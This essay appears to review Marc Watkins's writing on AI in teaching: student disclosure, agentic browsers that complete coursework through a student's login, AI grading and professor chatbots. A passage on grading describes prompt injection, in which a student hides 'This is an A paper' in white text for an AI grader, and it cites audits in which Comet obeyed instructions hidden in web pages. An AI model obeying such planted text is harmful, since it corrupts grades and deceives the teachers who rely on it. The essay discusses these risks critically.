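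The friction comes in that last step, when a student who has saved an hour with a chatbot has to stop and work out what else it did. Watkins told Perusall that he cares more about hearing this from students than about taking off points. Their answers showed him that, besides using AI to write whole essays, students bounced ideas off it, worked from skeleton outlines, and asked for feedback, some of which they ignored.

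But this friction comes too late if a chatbot found the argument and drafted the essay. The student has already missed the difficulty the assignment was meant to provide, and describing what was lost does not make up for it. The form works best when a teacher has kept AI out of the stages that matter, which is why the Norton guide puts a course's goals before its policy.

The choices are also flattering to students. A student can report having "substantially edited the output" or having expanded AI paragraphs with "knowledge and creativity", but there is no option for having pasted in a paragraph unread. In *Reflection Assignments and Open Disclosure of AI*, Miriam Moore, who teaches English at the University of North Georgia, admired the form but doubted how much reflection it would produce. She cites research showing that students use assigned reflections to manage their image, which one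 study calls "sunshining". Since middle school, she writes, her students have learned to assure teachers that they learned what they were supposed to. She would also add questions about the labour, copyright and privacy problems behind the tools.

### When a disclosure is false

According to Moore, Watkins admits that students could have AI write the evaluation too, but believes most are "eager for mechanisms to show how they used AI tools". Some will be, but the incentives still favour hiding AI use. Suppose one student reports that a chatbot drafted two paragraphs, which she revised, and spends twenty minutes on the questions. Another had a chatbot write the whole essay, ticks "no AI" at every stage and has nothing to reflect on. Unless somebody checks, the second student avoids the extra work by lying and faces no penalty.

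Students who honestly disclose AI use can also lose some trust. In experiments by Schilke and Reimann (2025), which Blomquist, Long and Gladd cite, participants often trusted people less after learning that those people had used AI. Watkins got this reaction himself when he disclosed, at the end of his post on process tracking, that Claude had written the last paragraph. One reader called the article fantastic but felt tricked, and said they would never have known without the note.

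In *trapped between generative AI and student surveillance*, Greenhalgh writes that he reluctantly allows AI if students disclose it. He suspects that some do not, but he refuses to use surveillance to find out. Watkins says teachers should hold students accountable when they break clear rules, which requires some way to establish that they did. Disclosure reduces the number of cases a teacher has to investigate but does not remove the need to investigate.

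Talking to the student is probably the best first step. Blomquist, Long and Gladd suggest describing what looks odd without assuming guilt. A statistics teacher who sees correct answers reached by a method the class has not covered might ask the student to explain one of the solutions. The explanation may show that the student learned the method from a tutor, or that the student cannot follow the solution. A student who has studied a chatbot's answer could also explain it, but would have learned some of the material by doing so.

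Honest students can also misjudge what they learned. Blomquist, Long and Gladd report a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people did better on reasoning tasks when they used AI but misjudged how well they had done. Those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. A sincere answer on Watkins's form may therefore be inaccurate about what the student learned, and AI literacy may not make it more accurate.

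### Whether students learn less

There is little direct evidence on how AI affects learning. Cognitive Resonance's *An illustrated guide to resisting "AI is inevitable" in education* quotes a Stanford report, with figures from October 2025, that calls research on how AI affects school students and teachers "still extremely limited". This leaves open whether Watkins's concern about handing over the work is justified. DAAF Guide's *On rethinking coursework expectations in the era of AI* says more definitely that very little learning happens when a student has ChatGPT summarise a hard reading, and that extended use of this kind seems to weaken understanding and skills. But the post is a commentary on other people's research.

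Two studies bear on the question indirectly. The Prindle Institute describes an MIT study in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity than other participants. That is consistent with their thinking less, but brain activity during a task does not measure what people can do afterwards. Blomquist, Long and Gladd report that Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed a million student conversations and found that in about 47% of them, students sought direct answers with little engagement. Some of those students may have been checking work they had already done.

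### Objections to friction

Some people who work with Watkins have doubts about friction. In *Does Education Really Require the F-Word?*, Ippolito (2026) questioned the word's popularity and tried to distinguish useful friction from useless friction. Six teachers and researchers discussed his essay in *Friction and Education* (Ippolito, Vee and colleagues, 2026), where he argued that people have always used writing to offload thought. He suggested giving students several possible conclusions and having them choose. Mark Marino liked that exercise but still wanted students to face a blank page, because people who cannot find the words often do not yet know what they think.

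Watkins replied that software companies remove friction to keep users happy, which makes sense in business but leaves a teacher unable to see what a student has learned. He also asked when friction stops helping and becomes punitive. WestEd, an education research organisation, partly answers this by distinguishing difficulty that builds learning from design flaws that most affect students who already face barriers. Drafting by hand in class may help one student think but only exhaust another who has trouble with handwriting. If the course teaches argument, the second student should be able to type.

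Alex Reid goes further and objects to the general practice of "engineering friction" into courses. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026), which summarised his post in July, does not mention Watkins. Reid argues that when designers reduce learning to predictable outcomes, they create routine work that AI can easily do. He thinks AI exposed this weakness in education but did not cause it, and that more instructional design will not fix it.

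The criticism fits Watkins's form rather well, since a chatbot can tick the boxes and write a thoughtful paragraph about its own shortcomings. It is less convincing when students annotate a text together or explain an essay to their teacher, because each question depends on the previous answer. But those conversations take time, and a form lets Watkins question all his students after every essay, which he could not do in person.

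## AI agents, automated grading and the conduct of AI companies

Watkins took up the subject of agentic browsers in the autumn of 2025, after Perplexity, a company known for its AI search engine, made its agentic browser, Comet, free for students. These browsers have a built-in AI agent that can read pages, click, type and submit forms. Watkins's disclosure form only works if students fill it in themselves, and an agentic browser could complete it for them, along with the essay and the quiz that came before it.

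### How an agent completes coursework

The student first logs in to Canvas or Blackboard as usual. The site gives the browser a token, a string of characters that identifies the student's account, and the browser sends it with every later request so that the student doesn't have to enter a password for each page. The agent works inside the same browser. It reads the page, a language model picks the next step, such as opening a quiz, and the browser carries it out. This repeats until the work is submitted. With a chatbot, the student still had to copy the question across and paste the answer back.

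The learning management system receives an agent's requests from the student's own computer, with a valid token. Two-step login doesn't help, because the student did sign in. *AI Agents, Browsers, and Assessment*, a handout for teachers that Harnish prepared with Google Gemini, notes that the logs look the same whether a student or an agent is clicking. Anthology, which then owned Blackboard, said current technology could not reliably identify agents, and Watkins told Teaching in Higher Ed that his own university had received the same message. Software can look for inhuman speed or odd mouse movements, but an agent can slow down, and a wrong guess would lock a real student out of a quiz.

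Issue *409* of The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter on academic cheating, compares Anthology to a builder who hears that strangers can remove the roof of a house he sold and wishes the owner luck. The comparison is a fair complaint about what colleges pay for. But a company needs monitoring software to see what is running on a student's laptop, and Watkins has his own objections to surveillance.

### The letter to Perplexity

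Watkins's *An Open Letter to Perplexity AI* (17 October 2025) objected to a series of video advertisements for Perplexity's Comet browser, one of which came from the company's own Facebook page. He says many of them follow the same script. An influencer posing as a student says a professor has emailed the class a warning about using AI, then notices that the professor used Comet to send it. The influencer then demonstrates the browser's features, calls the professor a hypocrite and promises to use AI to cheat or get even.

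Watkins thought Perplexity's advertising was worse than OpenAI's offer of free ChatGPT during final exams or Google's offer of a free year of Gemini, because it showed students how the product could do their coursework. One reader replied that the other companies also want a generation that cannot manage without their tools. That may be true, but it is much easier to hold a company to account for an advertisement that promises cheating than for a suspected motive.

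Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, had publicly taken the opposite position. *Perplexity's 31-year-old CEO horrified...* (Roytburg, 2025) described a 16-second clip in which Comet completed what looked like a 45-minute web design assignment on Coursera, an online course site. The developer who posted it boasted of completing the course. Srinivas replied, "Absolutely don't do this," which Watkins used as his subtitle. Watkins described the clip as showing an entire course, though it showed one assignment. He thought Srinivas seemed unaware of his own company's marketing, and that the contradiction damaged colleges' trust in the whole industry.

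Watkins called for a boycott, writing that no school or university should buy Comet and that everyone should seriously consider cancelling any Perplexity subscription they had. He had enjoyed using Perplexity himself and knew other professors who did.

Watkins also admitted, "I'm not sure how effective Comet is at completing assignments." He relied on a demonstration by another teacher, Josh Brake, that he thought looked impressive. His complaint about the advertisements holds either way, since selling a cheating tool is wrong even if it works poorly. But the urgency of the problem depended on how well Comet worked, and the early evidence was thin. Mills reported the same month, in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, that Comet had gone straight to completing quizzes in a test Canvas account, but she gave no scores.

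By early 2026, a developer had released Einstein, an agent that could log in to Canvas, watch recorded lectures and submit homework. According to Educators Technology's *Agentic AI in Education* (2026), he branded it as a cheating tool to force a debate about how unprepared colleges were, and more than 124,000 people visited the site within 48 hours. Legal letters from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and from Instructure, the company behind Canvas, brought it down within a week. But the underlying technology is open source, so anyone with basic technical skills can rebuild it.

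### Boycotts, barriers and course design

Benjamin Riley, founder of the consultancy Cognitive Resonance, joined the boycott but thought it was unlikely to succeed. In Cognitive Resonance's *AI "agents," man*, he predicted that another bad actor would appear for each one critics stopped, as soon happened with Einstein. The boycott was also weak because students were getting Comet free, so colleges could embarrass Perplexity but had few purchases to withhold.

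Mills wants technical barriers to stop AI agents from doing students' work. AI companies could instruct their agents not to complete work while logged in to a student's account, or label the agents so that websites can block them. Learning management systems could look for patterns of agent activity, and campuses could block known agentic browsers on their Wi-Fi. As a precedent, she cites Google's decision to pause a "Homework help" button in Chrome after a *Washington Post* columnist wrote about it, though one of her readers thought Google had only moved the button to a deeper menu.

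Riley thinks AI companies have no incentive to build such barriers while colleges are so eager to adopt AI. Instructure's conduct partly supports him. Mills found that the company had marked a request to block agents "Will not consider". It later acted against Einstein, but it has also released its own agent, IgniteAI. The James G. Martin Center's *Agentic AI Comes for Teaching* describes how IgniteAI can write rubrics, grade and build course sites for professors. A company that sells its own agent is unlikely to ban agents altogether, although it could still try to keep them out of student accounts.

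Barriers would not stop open-source agents. Mills hoped that most students would lack the expertise to run one, but that looks less likely since Einstein appeared. Still, blocking the popular browsers would probably stop many students who would never install anything else. Colleges also have more power over learning management companies than over Perplexity. Harnish points out that colleges' multimillion-dollar contracts with these companies come up for renewal.

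Philippa Hardman, who writes about learning design, blames the design of online courses and argues that agents will force colleges to improve them. Mills agrees that courses should be more motivating but doubts that this solves the problem, because a student who has an agent do the homework may never find out what the homework was. She also thinks it makes no sense to leave individual teachers to handle this alone.

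### Watkins's remedies for online courses

In November 2025, John Warner interviewed Watkins about agents for Inside Higher Ed. The University of Missouri System (2025) listed the interview for its staff under the title "Agentic AI Invading the LMS and Other Things We Should Know". On 4 December the *Chronicle* published Watkins's column "Can Educators Counter 'Agentic AI'?"

The column's main concern is trust in online degrees, according to Hayadan's *Fear*, a summary on an Israeli science site. If an agent can post in the forum, submit the papers and sit the exams, nobody can tell what an online degree certifies. Colleges may then return to teaching on campus and shut out people who depend on studying online. WCET (2026), an association for digital learning, published a similar warning from someone in a community college system, who feared that universities would stop accepting fully online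 courses for transfer. That would affect many students. Mills cites a study in which 57% of the courses California's community colleges offered in 2023 were fully online.

A reader of the Hayadan summary objected that students could always get someone else to take an online course for them. That is true, but they usually have to pay that person, and Comet was free.

Watkins proposed adding friction in five ways, none of which requires software that is supposed to recognise an agent. The first is to check the system's records for implausible completion times. This would catch the student in the Coursera clip, who finished a 45-minute task in seconds. It won't catch a student who tells the agent to take an hour, which is easy for agents in late 2026 because they can work for hours without supervision. The check can also flag a student who wrote the answers offline and pasted them in, so an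 instructor should ask the student about a suspicious time before making any accusation.

Releasing material in stages stops an agent from finishing the whole course in one night, but a student can still have an agent log in every Monday to complete the new unit. The restriction is harder on honest students than on those who use agents, particularly honest students who work ahead before a run of night shifts.

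Checkpoints, such as a proposal, an outline and a draft, help students learn because a teacher can correct a bad idea early. They are a weak defence against AI agents if students only have to upload something at each stage, because a current agent can write the proposal and then a rough draft that appears to be based on it. Mills imagines that an agent could complete much of her own online course, which includes many process assignments. A checkpoint is more useful when the teacher asks the student to explain a choice in a live conversation.

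For video assignments, Watkins has had students share their screens and talk through the piece they are working on, so that they don't just read a chatbot's script to the camera. This makes cheating harder, but a student can still rehearse an explanation written by an AI agent, and software can now generate the voice and face too. Bonni Stachowiak, who interviewed him for Teaching in Higher Ed, thought few students would go as far as cloning themselves. She may be right about most students, but how many do it will depend on how easy the tools become to use. A short live call with unexpected questions is safer than a recording.

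Agents undermine structured peer feedback the most. An agent can read a classmate's draft and return sensible comments in the required format. A student may spend an evening reviewing a draft written by an agent, or revising in response to an agent's comments. Peer feedback is still worth assigning for its own sake, ideally in a live meeting.

Teachers often defend such measures as layers of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. That works only if the measures have different weaknesses. Suppose each of the five checks catches 30% of students who use agents. If the checks fail independently, together they catch about 83%. But if the same well-instructed agent gets past all five, the total stays near 30%. All of Watkins's remedies except live conversation have roughly the same weakness, because an agent that can follow a schedule and write convincing prose gets past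 them.

By March 2026 Watkins seemed to have reached a similar conclusion, telling Teaching in Higher Ed that asynchronous courses, which have no live meetings, would probably not last much longer in their present form. He did not blame students for using AI in some of these courses, and said a teacher who cannot tell an AI agent from a student probably does not see enough of the student. He had also piloted optional handwritten notebooks in an online class, and was considering having students upload photos of the pages for AI to transcribe. Students could still copy a chatbot's answer by hand, but that would take some effort. He advised teachers to decide which parts of a course need to be secure and to stop trying to secure the rest.

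### The case against AI grading

In October 2025 the Modern Language Association called on lawmakers, AI developers and learning management companies to prevent a "fully automated loop" in which software both completes and grades assignments. Watkins's *The Dangers of using AI to Grade*, written shortly before his letter to Perplexity, discusses teachers' part in that loop. One of his examples was GPTZero, an AI detection company that had begun offering teachers an AI grading assistant.

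Watkins's main argument is that a student who hands in an essay assumes someone will read it. He holds that a writing teacher's job is to follow how each student develops, and that checking a machine's analysis is no substitute. He also warns that once a college accepts machine grading, it can add value only by cutting more of its costly human labour.

His weakest argument is that AI graders cannot be trusted because no one can audit how they reach a decision. A teacher can check the grade and comments against the essay, even though a model's account of its own reasoning may well be unreliable. Human grading also has faults, as Watkins has since acknowledged. He told Teaching in Higher Ed that if he marked alphabetically, students whose names begin with W would get worse feedback because he would be tired by then.

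A more practical objection is that students can turn the hidden-instruction trick, known as prompt injection, against a teacher's AI grader. A student could write "This is an A paper" in tiny white letters that the teacher won't notice. Watkins presented this as a prediction and gave no classroom cases, but Roytburg reported that security audits had found Comet obeying instructions hidden in web pages. Converting essays to plain text would expose the crude version of the trick, though a teacher who has handed the grading to AI may not look at the text.

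Watkins concedes that teachers have strong reasons to use AI grading tools. Nearly half of American faculty are part-time, he writes, and 70% are on year-to-year contracts with no hope of tenure. In an advertisement for Brisk, a popular grading tool, a teacher said it had cut a full day's marking to an hour. Watkins has said he could have an agent grade his students' essays while he walked across campus for coffee, but he does not do this.

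Careful AI grading may not save much time. In *Should faculty use AI for feedback and assessment?*, jstrainor reviewed the research, found that AI does best on the most mechanical tasks, and warned that the oversight it needs may use up the hours saved. If so, the big savings come mostly from not reading the essays, which is what Watkins objects to. Times Higher Education's *Academics risk 'losing craft of feedback' if outsourced to AI* (2026) reports on a paper that calls the productivity gains a "false economy" because academics could lose their skill at giving feedback.

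Warner recommended the post but used harsher terms than Watkins. In Engaged Education's *If You Use AI to Grade Student Writing, Stop or Quit*, he told teachers who grade writing with AI to stop or leave the profession. Watkins leaves the choice to colleagues and allows AI a limited part in feedback. The Norton guide puts peer feedback before AI feedback, an order based on a University of California, Davis project. Watkins praises the project because its students compare the two kinds of feedback and decide what to use.

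Watkins discussed oral exams run by AI in *What We Give Up When We Let AI Decide* (2026). Panos Ipeirotis, who teaches at New York University, had used a voice agent to question his students and three AI models to grade the transcripts, for a total of $15. He reviewed the transcripts and found the models less biased than he was. In his survey, 83% of students found the exam more stressful and only 13% preferred the format, but 70% agreed that it tested their understanding.

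Watkins accepted that the exam had worked but still opposed it, so better models will not resolve his objection. He thinks AI may assist with assessment but should never replace a person, because students learn partly by having another human take their ideas seriously. A college that wants only a reliable grade could reasonably disagree, and most of Ipeirotis's students thought the exam measured something.

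The post ends with ten scenarios Watkins had given more than 60 faculty members at that winter's AI Institute for Teachers. In one, a colleague saves 10 to 15 hours a week by grading with AI and spends them on career-advancing research. In another, AI grading spreads across a university until the administration raises class sizes, leaving teachers with more students and less contact with them. Watkins doubts that bans on AI grading would work. He suggests that colleges agree on a role for AI through discussion, or reduce assessment to an amount teachers can manage. Of these ideas, only reducing assessment directly cuts the workload. At the end of the 2026 post, he asks teachers to choose every day not to grade with AI, which is a lot to ask of someone on a one-year contract.

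### Chatbot "twins" of professors

Watkins also opposes "digital twins" of professors, chatbots that some teachers make for their students by uploading their own writing. He argued against the practice in an EdSurge podcast and a follow-up post, "The Artifice of Twinning". In one of his ten scenarios, a university offers a professor a semester's research leave on condition that the professor licenses his or her name, image and work to an AI that will teach and grade in the meantime.

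A chatbot with access to the syllabus could be useful to a student with a question at midnight, but calling it the professor's twin suggests that the professor endorses answers he or she has probably never seen. Watkins has also used a simulated person. He had AI play an 18-year-old student and ask questions about his course materials, which showed him where his instructions were unclear. No student mistook the persona for a real person, and it didn't replace any contact with his class.

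### Companies, campus purchases and regulation

Watkins's criticism of Perplexity began before Comet. In the open letter he recalls pplx-70, a language model the company released in 2023 without meaningful safeguards. He reviewed it at the time and was shocked that it had no moral limits on what it would produce. Perplexity later withdrew it. He sees the same impulse in OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica and in its video app Sora 2, which he compared to the worst parts of TikTok. He calls it an open question whether technology companies have a duty to shape public morals, but he argues more firmly that their marketing should match the values they profess.

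Watkins also criticizes the colleges that buy from these companies. He wrote that universities adopting AI across a whole campus are paying for "the illusion of control", because they imagine they can then manage how students use it. Downes said this "rings totally right", but he was unconvinced by Watkins's argument in the same post that spending millions on access makes little sense when the technology changes faster than teachers can adapt. Watkins's *Before You Buy AI for Your Campus, Read This* describes companies struggling to sell colleges what they had already given away. His *Your Campus Already Has AI* points out that AI also arrives through updates to software a college already has, without any vote by faculty or students.

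Watkins is right that licensing a chatbot doesn't let a college control students who have other chatbots on their phones. A licence can still protect privacy, as his own university's does. Privacy may justify some licences, provided the college doesn't expect them to stop cheating.

Watkins has said he is more convinced than ever that governments will limit access to tools like ChatGPT by age, but he added that he was not sure this would be a good thing.

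### Describing AI in human terms, and AI safety

Watkins thinks people misjudge AI when they describe it as if it were human. In *AI's Illusion of Reason*, he compared AI to the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine first shown in 1770. It drew audiences for 84 years, but a man was hidden inside. Watkins grants that a language model's ability to predict patterns is impressive and useful, but says it does not make the model conscious.

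Audrey Watters, who writes about the history of education technology, objected that Watkins had used the Turk without examining its imperialism and its "exoticized alterity". The figure at the chessboard wore Ottoman robes and a turban, and European audiences came partly for its exoticism. Her criticism doesn't refute his warning about human language, but he did leave out this part of the illusion's appeal.

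A more basic problem with the analogy is that a reader who took it literally would underestimate current AI models. The Turk couldn't play chess without the man inside, whereas these models do the work themselves, including new mathematical proofs. Watkins seems aware of this danger, because in the Perplexity letter he urged critics to stop saying that AI is bad at everything and to admit when it works.

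Watkins has said little about the risk that advanced AI systems might escape human control or cause a catastrophe. He has written instead about missing safeguards, privacy, hidden instructions and agents that impersonate students. He is also concerned about the speed of progress. At the end of 2025, he noted in *What Agency Means in the Era of Automation* that even Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, felt he could not keep up, and concluded that colleges should cultivate students' ability to act for themselves. He does not appear to have taken a public position on whether AI could cause human extinction, although he and Monroe offer the question for class discussion. When he called AI grading an "existential threat", he meant a threat to education.
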